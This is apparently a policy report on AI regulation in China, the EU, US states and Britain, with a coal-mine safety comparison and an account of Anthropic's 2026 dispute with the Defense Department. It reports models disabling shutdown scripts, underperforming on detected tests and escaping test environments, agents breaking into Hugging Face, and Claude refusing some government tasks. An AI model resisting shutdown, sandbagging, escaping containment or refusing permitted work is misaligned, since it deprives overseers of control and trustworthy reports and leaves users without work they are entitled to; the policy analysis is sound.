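The tests mainly check for prohibited content. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, described the testing method in a technical document in February 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The document lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, promoting terrorism or spreading false information. Nine concern discrimination, and most of the rest concern commercial misconduct and violations of other people's rights, including privacy.

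The document sets numerical pass marks. A developer must not use a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of a sample from it is illegal or harmful. Staff must also read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole training set, and at least 96 per cent of them must be acceptable. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers to 1,000 of them must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions. It must also refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted questions, some of them about Chinese politics and history, so a developer cannot pass by making the chatbot refuse to discuss every sensitive subject.

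Pass marks of this kind suit harms that grow with the number of bad answers, but not weakest-link risks, where one bad answer can be enough to cause serious harm. If a model refuses a dangerous request 95 per cent of the time, independently at each attempt, the probability that it will answer at least once in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. This matters far more if the answer helps someone make a pathogen than if it is an insult. None of the 31 categories explicitly mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, though an official could presumably class some such answers under national security.

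The Cyberspace Administration publishes completed filings but no figures for refusals, so outsiders cannot work out how often the tests stop a model. But they can see that developers have built the required filters, keyword lists and question banks. The procedure has clearly changed how companies handle prohibited speech, and registration alone would probably have changed much less.

### What the register misses

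As Qian's records showed, the register omits most new versions of filed models. The Cyberspace Administration's notice for September and October 2026 records a change to just one filing, at a time when leading developers were releasing new models every few months. TC260's document requires a provider to repeat its security assessment after an important update, but the provider conducts the assessment itself.

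DeepSeek's V3.2 model is an example of what can pass through this gap. The company carried out no documented safety testing before publishing the model's parameters, according to *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post that argues for compulsory safety policies in China. DeepSeek may have tested the model privately, but its registration dates from an earlier model and so doesn't show whether it tested V3.2.

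The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can train a model and use it for its own research without filing anything. A company that sells only abroad is also exempt, though China's separate export rules may apply. The exemption makes sense for a regulator concerned with public opinion, but it means the measures don't cover the period when a developer first discovers what a new model can do and could first lose control of it.

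Another rule now covers part of that period. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies finalised measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees, which review AI projects before they begin. Some high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, notes that the final text removed a phrase that had required committees only "where conditions permit". The measures cover much more than the register does. Their effect on conduct is harder to predict, because the first reviewers normally work for the institution whose project they review, and much of the detail on how to judge a project is still to come.

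Many providers probably also stay off the register when they should be on it. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI, officials dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is over six times the number of filed services and registered applications combined. Some may have been registered products with illegal content, and the count may include very small products. Still, officials evidently found many of them by searching the market. Officials also counted 55,000 new generative AI companies in the first half of the year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*. Most presumably resell or adapt other companies' models, and many will never launch a public service.

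### Frontier risks in the standards

Chinese standard-setters have written about extreme risks for several years without requiring developers to test for them. TC260's February 2024 document told providers to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, or that could be used to make malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of these risks. The first draft of the national standard, in May 2024, did not specify long-term risks, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

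The subject moved instead into TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the committee has issued every September since 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that version 2.0 showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Version 2.0 was not binding, but they thought it might preview future standards. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it also introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread.

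TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more specific. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, and models that broke out of a test environment and entered real systems to improve their scores. It warns that AI has begun to improve itself in a way that could exceed people's ability to predict and control it. It also notes that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and that the developer cannot then repair every copy. A new appendix covers agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

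The framework is still voluntary guidance, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed by the state broadcaster CCTV in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. That could give it some force, because developers need the regulator's approval for their next product. But regulators can only measure what they have tests for. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre, said in September that China still lacked routine professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

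Better tests are being developed. CAICT extended its voluntary safety benchmark to frontier risks in February 2026, as AI Safety in China reported. TC260 has proposed eight standards for agents and wants six of them within a year or two. The Cyberspace Administration could apply a few of these tests to every new public service, without a new law or office, by making them a condition of filing, though they would still miss updates and internal use. It had not done so by late 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written about version 2.0, says the agency prefers yearly guidance to new binding rules.

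### The rules on human-like AI

Binding rules on a narrower subject had a quick effect in 2026. On 10 April, the Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions and similar services, which took effect on 15 July. It applies to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" and exempts tutoring programs and office assistants. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and they need a parent's consent for users under 14. If a user appears suicidal, the provider must provide help and contact a guardian or emergency contact. An earlier draft would have required a human to take over the conversation, which would have been much harder with millions of users.

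Li, a lawyer who advises companies on Chinese data rules, reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that some major platforms suspended their role-play characters while they reviewed the new duties, but does not name the platforms. This is better evidence of reach than a count of filings, because companies suspended a popular feature that they would otherwise have kept. They were responding to specific duties with a set date, which fits Lieberthal's account of how Chinese officials respond to clear instructions.

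The evidence is limited because large platforms have the most to lose from a dispute with the regulator, and nobody has reported what the hundreds of small companion apps did. Suspension may also have been temporary. Only one of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October was a human-like interactive service, so either few providers had returned by filing or most were still waiting.

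### Coal: from 80,000 mines to fewer than 5,000

AI registration is too new to show whether a Chinese regulator can make thousands of small producers safe, but coal mining provides several decades of evidence. In the mid-1990s China had roughly 80,000 coal mines, most of them small pits run by townships, villages or private owners. Many had poor ventilation, no proper survey of the rock and no reliable way to measure methane, which caused the worst explosions.

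According to official figures for 2006, China's large state mines reported about 0.6 deaths per million tonnes of coal, and the small township mines reported almost 4. Smaller state mines, run by cities and counties, had a death rate between the two. Township mines produced somewhat over a third of the coal but accounted for about 70 per cent of the deaths.

The central government first tried to close the small pits in 1998, when it ordered 25,800 of them to close. Many kept operating without reporting it, and statisticians later had to raise the output figures for those years. Local governments depended on the pits for revenue and jobs, and some officials held stakes in them. When the central government ordered officials to give up their stakes in 2005, more than 4,500 officials and managers of state enterprises declared one.

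Later campaigns combined closures with mergers. From 2008, Shanxi, then the leading coal province, told large companies to take over small mines and generally required each merged mine to produce at least 900,000 tonnes a year. The number of mines in the province fell from about 2,600 to about 1,050, and the number of owners fell from about 2,200 to about 130. The national mine counts in the table are rounded.

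| Year | Coal mines | Reported deaths | Deaths per million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 25,000 | 5,938 | 2.8 |
| 2010 | 14,000 | 2,433 | 0.75 |
| 2015 | 10,000 | 598 | 0.16 |
| 2020 | under 5,000 | 225 | 0.06 |

With fewer mines, inspectors could visit each one more often. If they made 50,000 visits a year, they could visit each of 25,000 mines twice, or each of 5,000 mines ten times. A large mine can also afford methane sensors that send readings to an office on the surface, where inspectors can check them. Its owner cannot easily shut the gate when an inspector arrives and reopen at night, as the owner of a small pit could.

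### Who supervised the mines

Control of the mines changed as well as their number. In 1998 the central government abolished the coal ministry and handed the large state mines to the provinces. In 2000 it set up a national mine safety inspectorate, whose local offices reported to the centre. Ruixue Jia and Huihua Nie used these reforms in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (2017) to study whether local control made mines more dangerous.

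Jia and Nie argued that a provincial regulator gains from local coal output and may therefore tolerate unsafe mines in return for revenue or bribes. If so, moving control to the provinces should raise death rates, especially where officials and mine managers can easily strike a deal. Jia and Nie compared provinces before and after control moved, and assumed that such deals were easier to make when the responsible official was a native of the province. Death rates rose with decentralisation, and rose more under native officials.

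Officials were not assigned to provinces at random, so the provinces that native officials governed may have differed in other ways. Collusion also helps to hide deaths, which would make the true effect larger than the measured one. But the study separates the effect of who supervised the mines from the effect of how many mines there were, which the national totals cannot do.

The finding bears on AI registration because cities that want local AI industries pay companies to file models, and provincial offices run the first tests. Filed models get a second review in Beijing, which guards against a lenient province, but the 955 registered applications do not. Collusion is therefore most likely in local registration, though these applications mostly depend on models that Beijing has already reviewed.

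### How much consolidation explains

Replacing small mines with large ones explains only part of the fall in deaths. In 2006 the national rate was about 2.0 deaths per million tonnes, while the rate in large state mines was 0.6. If those mines had dug all the coal that year, the national rate would have been less than a third of what it was. By 2020 the national rate was 0.06, a tenth of the large state mines' 2006 rate. Moving production to the safer mines can therefore explain roughly a threefold fall, and the remaining tenfold fall came from mines becoming safer than the large state mines had been in 2006.

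Technology caused much of the fall in deaths per million tonnes of coal. Machines replaced miners at the coal face, engineers drained methane before digging, and production moved to Inner Mongolia and Shaanxi, where thick seams suit large mines and some coal lies near enough to the surface for open pits. Machinery also lowers the death rate per tonne by raising output. If each miner produces three times as much coal, the rate falls by two-thirds even when the work is just as dangerous for each miner. Consolidation also contributed, because few township pits could have afforded the machines.

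Rising incomes gave miners other job options and made deaths more expensive. From 2011, the standard lump sum for a death at work was twenty times the average yearly disposable income in cities, so it rose as incomes grew. Political pressure also grew, including through yearly limits on deaths that the central government set for local officials.

Underreporting makes the early and late figures uncertain. In July 2008 an explosion at the Lijiawa mine in Hebei killed 35 people, and the owner and local officials concealed it for almost three months, partly by bribing journalists. Pressure to meet a death limit can encourage concealment, but concealment is unlikely to account for most of the improvement. Even if the 2005 figure was complete and the true number of deaths in 2020 was ten times the reported number, the rate would still have fallen by almost 80 per cent.

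### Where the comparison with AI fails

A campaign that closes 20,000 illegal coal pits but misses a hundred still saves most of the lives it could, because each pit adds separately to the death toll. Partial success helps much less against a weakest-link risk, where a single failure can be enough to cause the full harm.

The relationship between size and danger is also reversed in AI compared with mining. Small mines were the most dangerous per tonne produced, so moving output to large companies immediately made mining safer. In AI, the largest developers usually have the most capable models, so closing a thousand small application makers would do little about loss of control. Mergers would help mainly with careless developers just behind the frontier, whose models are capable enough to do damage and whose safety teams are small or absent.

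Mine inspectors also had better information than AI regulators have. A mine stays in one place, inspectors can measure the methane in its air, and regulators can learn from each fatal accident. A developer can copy an AI model in minutes or retrain it after a test, and no agreed instrument measures a model's tendency to deceive. A regulator that waited for a record of deaths before deciding which AI developers to close would act too late.

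Above all, the central government wanted fewer coal mines and eventually forced local governments to accept that, but it has shown no comparable wish to have fewer AI developers.

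## Rules that apply only above a size threshold

China requires companies to file any chatbot they open to the public, however few people use it. The European Union and three American states put their heaviest duties on organisations above a certain size and leave the rest mostly alone. One reason is that small companies would find the fixed cost of safety testing hardest to afford. A threshold also lets a small regulator concentrate on a few firms. In the sum for reach, c is 0 for every developer below the threshold, so this approach works only if the developers above it do most of the risky work.

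Legislatures have measured size by number of users, revenue and the computation used to train a model. The number of users indicates how widely harmful material can spread, revenue indicates what a company can afford, and computation is a rough guide to what a model can do.

| Rule | Line | Status in December 2026 | Above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | In force | About 25 services in early 2026 |
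| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | About 12 developers worldwide by mid-2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 | A few companies |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A few companies |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Same as California | Enacted in mid-2026, with audits from 2028 | A few companies |

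### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, was the first state law aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets two thresholds. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A frontier developer whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

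Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models are. A lab that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has few customers can train a leading model and face only the lighter duties. The revenue test also takes effect late. A company whose sales for the year pass $500 million in March 2027 would not count as "large" until January 2028, by which time its best model would probably have lost its lead.

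California's legislators expected the size thresholds to become outdated. They wrote in the statute that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still lists which companies to cover among the open questions in carrying out the law.

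New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model and can inherit much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. Amendments in March 2026 removed distilled models and adopted California's wording (Maldonado, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*). The state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois copied the definitions but became the first state to require a yearly independent audit of large developers (KPMG, *State AI Safety Laws*, 2026). California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's sales for a company with revenue of $500 million. New York and Illinois can fine up to $3 million for repeated violations.

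A developer can be far above the size threshold and still have an accident that the law doesn't cover. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The law was meant to give early warning, but it counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and property damage must generally exceed $1 billion.

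In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on wider incident reporting, mandatory independent checks and emergency shutdown. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, adds that a federal Justice Department litigation task force is targeting California's AI laws. The state's attorney general and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

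### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU also has two thresholds, both lower than California's. A model that can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train counts as general-purpose, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Its provider must document the model and have a copyright policy. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

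A model that reaches the higher threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model should not be classified this way. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is dangerous on other criteria, a power that California's officials lack.

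By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models above 10^25 FLOP from 12 developers, some of which may not offer those models in Europe. Seven of the developers are American, and three are Chinese: ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold but too close to rule out. Alibaba and DeepSeek had none of the 33 models, though they may have had some of the 22. This fits the prediction that many capable developers in a dispersed ecosystem would stay below a compute threshold. Chinese models have grown since then, so a newer count would probably include more Chinese developers.

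Providers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories. Seven are widely known: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and no major Chinese developer is on the list. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta declined to sign.

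Of the 12 developers that Epoch AI found above the threshold, only five have signed the safety chapter. The other seven still have legal duties for any model that large they sell in the EU, but must prove compliance another way. Most of the smaller signatories probably have no model large enough for that chapter to apply.

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents and access to models, order corrections, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Three weeks later, the office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

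When enforcement of the AI Act began, 36 people worked in the office's evaluation unit (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That would be three for each of the 12 developers, far fewer than the American nuclear regulator has for each site. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

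### The Digital Services Act

The EU has a longer record of applying size-based rules to online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess each year the risks it creates for society and must reduce them. It must also pay for an independent yearly audit, publish a searchable archive of its advertisements and give researchers access to data. Smaller platforms have lighter duties, such as acting on reports of illegal content, and national regulators supervise most of these platforms.

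The Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023. By early 2026 the number had reached about 25, including Temu, Shein and several pornography sites. The platforms choose and pay their auditors, mostly large accounting firms, which published their first reports in late 2024. Some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so the reports were least useful on those disputed duties.

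The Commission imposed the first fine, of €120 million, on the social network X in December 2025, two years after opening its investigation. The fine was for misleading "verified" badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. The investigation into illegal content was still open. The Commission got a much faster result from TikTok, which launched an app in April 2024 that paid users in France and Spain to watch videos. TikTok suspended the payments within days of the Commission threatening to ban them, and promised that August never to bring them back. With only a few firms to watch, officials could catch a new product in its first weeks.

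The designated companies pay for their own supervision through a yearly fee, capped at 0.05 per cent of worldwide net income. A company that makes a loss pays nothing, however risky its service is. The fee raised roughly €45 million in its first year. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the fees of Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in place while the Commission corrected this. The Commission had about 130 people working on the law at the start of 2025 and planned to reach about 200, or around eight for each service.

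Duties that apply only above the user threshold have also reached an AI product. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation into X over its Grok tool in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform. The same tool on a small website would not have faced those duties.

Companies count their own users, and that count can determine whether the strictest rules apply to them. The fashion retailer Zalando argued in court that only about 30 million people used the part of its site that the law covers. It lost in 2025 because it could not separate them from its other 50 million or so users. The messaging service Telegram reported about 41 million EU users in February 2024, just too few for the strictest rules to apply, even though police forces and researchers had long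 complained of criminal and extremist groups there. French authorities arrested its founder that August under ordinary criminal law.

There is little direct evidence on whether the Digital Services Act has pushed harmful activity onto smaller services. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) studied a similar, earlier case in which two communities moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but users who moved with one of them, a forum for Donald Trump supporters, showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation. Pressure on large platforms can therefore reduce total harmful activity while moving some of the worst of it to places that regulators watch less.

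### Small but risky services in Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers more than 100,000 services, by official estimates, and requires all of them to deal with illegal content and protect children. A few large "Category 1" services have extra duties, such as giving adults tools to avoid content that promotes suicide. The House of Lords changed an "and" to an "or" in the bill so that ministers could put a service in this category because of its features alone, however few users it had.

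Campaigners wanted ministers to use this power on suicide forums and extremist sites. The BBC had linked one forum, with tens of thousands of members, to at least 50 deaths in Britain. The regulator, Ofcom, nevertheless recommended thresholds of 34 million British users for services that recommend content, or 7 million for those that also let users reshare it. The government adopted them, arguing that the rules on illegal content already covered small sites.

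Both sides were partly right. In April 2025 Ofcom opened its first investigation under the act into that same forum, without needing the extra category. The forum blocked British visitors, but they could still reach a copy of the site. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for withholding information, and the US-based company refused to pay. A higher category would have given these sites more duties, which they would have ignored. For small foreign sites, Ofcom's main difficulty was enforcement, so p was low even where c was already 1.

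A service's size can also overstate its risk. The Wikimedia Foundation challenged the British size thresholds in court in 2025 because they might place Wikipedia in Category 1. It lost, but the judge left room for a later challenge.

### Whether danger follows training computation

A large audience is part of the danger on platforms, because false or hateful material does more harm when more people see it. An AI model can help make a weapon even with only one user, so the AI laws use computation to estimate a model's ability instead of counting its users. Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for the thresholds chosen. The Biden administration first used 10^26 FLOP in a 2023 order that has since been revoked. No model on the market had reached that threshold at the time.

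Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with little computing power will approach the ability of the leaders. They start from a scaling law, an equation fitted to past training runs. It relates a model's loss L, which measures how badly it predicts text, to its training computation C:

L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 30 per cent of the remaining loss above 1.7, so each improvement is smaller than the last. Cheaper chips and better algorithms let anyone with a fixed budget buy about 3.9 times as much effective computation each year. The leaders also multiply their spending by about 3.6 each year, so their effective computation grows about 14-fold.

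Suppose a developer always spends $1,000 and starts level with the leaders. The gap in loss would peak at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then fall to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computation may not keep advanced abilities from spreading, and that regulators may need to target data, algorithms or research breakthroughs instead.

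The evidence for this is mixed. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (pieces of text) to run, the best had come close to the best models at any price on a test of general knowledge. This shows that good models are getting cheaper to use, but the data on training costs were inconclusive, and the gap there may even have been growing. Gundlach and colleagues also accept that the equation describes models that imitate human text. It may fail for models that learn by trial and error, and small differences in loss can matter a lot in contests such as the one between a hacker and a defender.

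Those who favour thresholds can argue that the developers with the most computation are usually the first to reach a dangerous ability. The same equations support this argument, since the $1,000 developer takes until about year 17 to reach a level that the leaders reach in year 9, and this delay grows even as the gap in loss shrinks. The delay matters because a model becomes dangerous when it reaches a certain ability, however far ahead the leaders are. Gundlach and colleagues call the period of a large lead a "governance window", in which trusted organisations could learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them.

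A serious competitor, though, with a tenth of the leaders' computation and the same growth rate, would be only ten to eleven months behind. The events of 2026 fit the idea that danger appears first at the largest companies, since Mythos and the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from companies above every size threshold. But a similar incident at a more secretive developer might never have become public.

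The abilities and number of models that a fixed compute threshold covers also change over time. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in a little over two years. Meanwhile, more models cross the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26 in April 2025. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26.

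Epoch AI points out that regulators must therefore either oversee many more models or raise the threshold. Raising it keeps the workload steady but exempts models as capable as those that originally worried legislators. That is reckless unless society has learned to defend itself against those models in the meantime. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself, whereas California's officials can only recommend a change to theirs.

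Maldonado would have a federal testing centre define frontier models by their dangerous abilities. This would match the rules to the risk more closely, but officials would have to test a model before they knew whether the law covered it. A developer can calculate how much computation it will use before training starts, and under SB 53, officials should prefer definitions that let developers know in advance whether the law applies to them. Computation seems most useful for deciding whose models to test, and the test results could then determine which duties apply.

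### A developer just under the line

Suppose a company plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and wants to avoid the EU's systemic-risk duties. It can cut the run by about a fifth, to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. According to the scaling law, the model's loss rises from about 1.839 to 1.844, or 0.3 per cent. Few customers would notice, and the company would avoid the cost of the extra risk assessments and incident reports.

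Training thresholds don't count the computation a model uses to answer questions, so a developer can stay below one and make up for the smaller training run by letting the model work longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts.

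Officials would struggle to check the company's figure. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a fifth below the EU threshold. To check its own method, Epoch AI estimated the model's training compute from its test scores and got 1.5 × 10^25, well above the threshold. Alibaba released the model before the EU's duties applied and had no evident reason to stay below the threshold, but an outsider could not have told from test scores which side the model was on. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify the computation developers report.

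Companies do respond to size thresholds in other areas of regulation. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found unusually many French firms with just under 50 employees, the size at which many labour rules begin. The leading AI laboratories are unlikely to stay below a threshold in the same way, because they would have to give up most of their computing power. Developers a little behind them have the most reason to do so, and their models may be capable enough to do damage. The Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, so a small cut in computing power is less likely to help a developer avoid the rules, provided the Commission's staff notice the model.

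## Government purchasing

A government can use contracts to impose conditions on suppliers of any size without passing a new law. In 1993, for example, President Clinton ordered that desktop computers bought by US agencies meet the new Energy Star standard, which required an idle machine to drop to 30 watts or less. The federal government was the world's largest buyer of computers. Manufacturers had little to gain from making a less efficient model for everyone else, so private customers got the energy-saving machines too. The order was only partly responsible for this change, because many manufacturers had already joined the scheme.

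A purchase condition becomes a general safety rule when suppliers change a product to win the state's business and then sell the changed product to everyone. The state must buy enough to justify the change, and officials must be able to check that the supplier has made it. A separate government version must also cost more than changing the product for all customers. Suppose a developer makes $50 million a year in profit from government contracts, and adding a required safeguard to all its models would cost $30 million. The developer would add the safeguard to keep the contracts. But if it could build a separate government version for $5 million, it would do that instead, and its other customers would see no change.

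AI developers can easily vary usage policies and filters between customers. Keeping separate standards for securing model weights or testing the underlying model is harder, because the government's version comes from the same laboratory and usually from the same base model. Purchasing conditions on how a company develops its models should therefore do the most to spread safety beyond government customers.

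### The federal rules on buying AI

Two White House memoranda of April 2025 set the general AI rules for American agencies and replaced those of the Biden administration, according to a Department of Energy acquisition letter (2026). One requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in decisions about benefits or medical care, before using it. The other directs them to prefer American products, avoid depending on a single supplier, and stop suppliers from training models on non-public government data without consent. The tests measure how a system performs in a particular job, so they would not normally reveal whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

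A third memorandum deals specifically with language models. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), the White House budget director, told agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Every supplier must provide:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which often summarises training, known risks and test scores
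- guidance for users
- a way for users to report biased answers

An agency can ask for more information, such as bias test results or a description of what the model's filters block. It can end the contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation.

These rules probably change developers' conduct very little. The leading American laboratories already publish most of the required documents, and the memorandum advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. Officials can easily check whether a supplier has sent a document, but checking whether a model is "truth-seeking" is much harder. The rules are also optional for national security systems and for models that an agency obtains under a free open-source licence. The rules expire in December 2027 unless the budget director extends them.

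The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has drafted its own AI contract clause. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have applied to all contracts for AI capabilities. Industry objected strongly, and GSA issued a heavily revised version in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). According to the law firm PilieroMazza, the new draft covered only GSA contracts in which a language model processes government data, but the duties it imposed under those contracts were more detailed and easier to enforce.

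Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were still unhappy, partly because the clause might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA issued the final clause around 1 October, ahead of the formal rulemaking process. It took effect on 19 October with some of the changes industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Large suppliers evidently influence purchase conditions as well as review before release.

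No leading developer publishes the share of its revenue that comes from government, but direct federal sales appear to be small. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's ran for two years, so it could bring in at most about $100 million a year, or 0.7 per cent of the $14 billion in annualised revenue the company reported in February 2026. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also offered civilian agencies a year's access for $1. A customer that pays so little has limited power to demand changes, unless it can influence what other customers buy.

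### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, tried to use its purchasing power to remove Anthropic's safety limits. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used a separate version called Claude Gov. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed work that ordinary customers could not use Claude for, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI would select and attack targets by itself.

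In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered on 9 January that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" term, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

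Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed within days and was narrower, excluding Anthropic from contracts and subcontracts involving national security systems.

The government argued that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how the military fights. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), similarly objected to a supplier becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The government also worried that Claude might be unreliable, because Anthropic trains limits into its models and Claude had refused some tasks for government users. According to the department, Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company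 for permission if they needed an exception, and an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The department feared that Anthropic might alter a future model to reflect its moral views.

Anthropic argued that it was describing the limits of its product. It did not think Claude was reliable enough to control lethal weapons without a human, and it thought the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. It accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. It also said it could not see, change or switch off a model once the department had installed it. The refusals cited most often by the government occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

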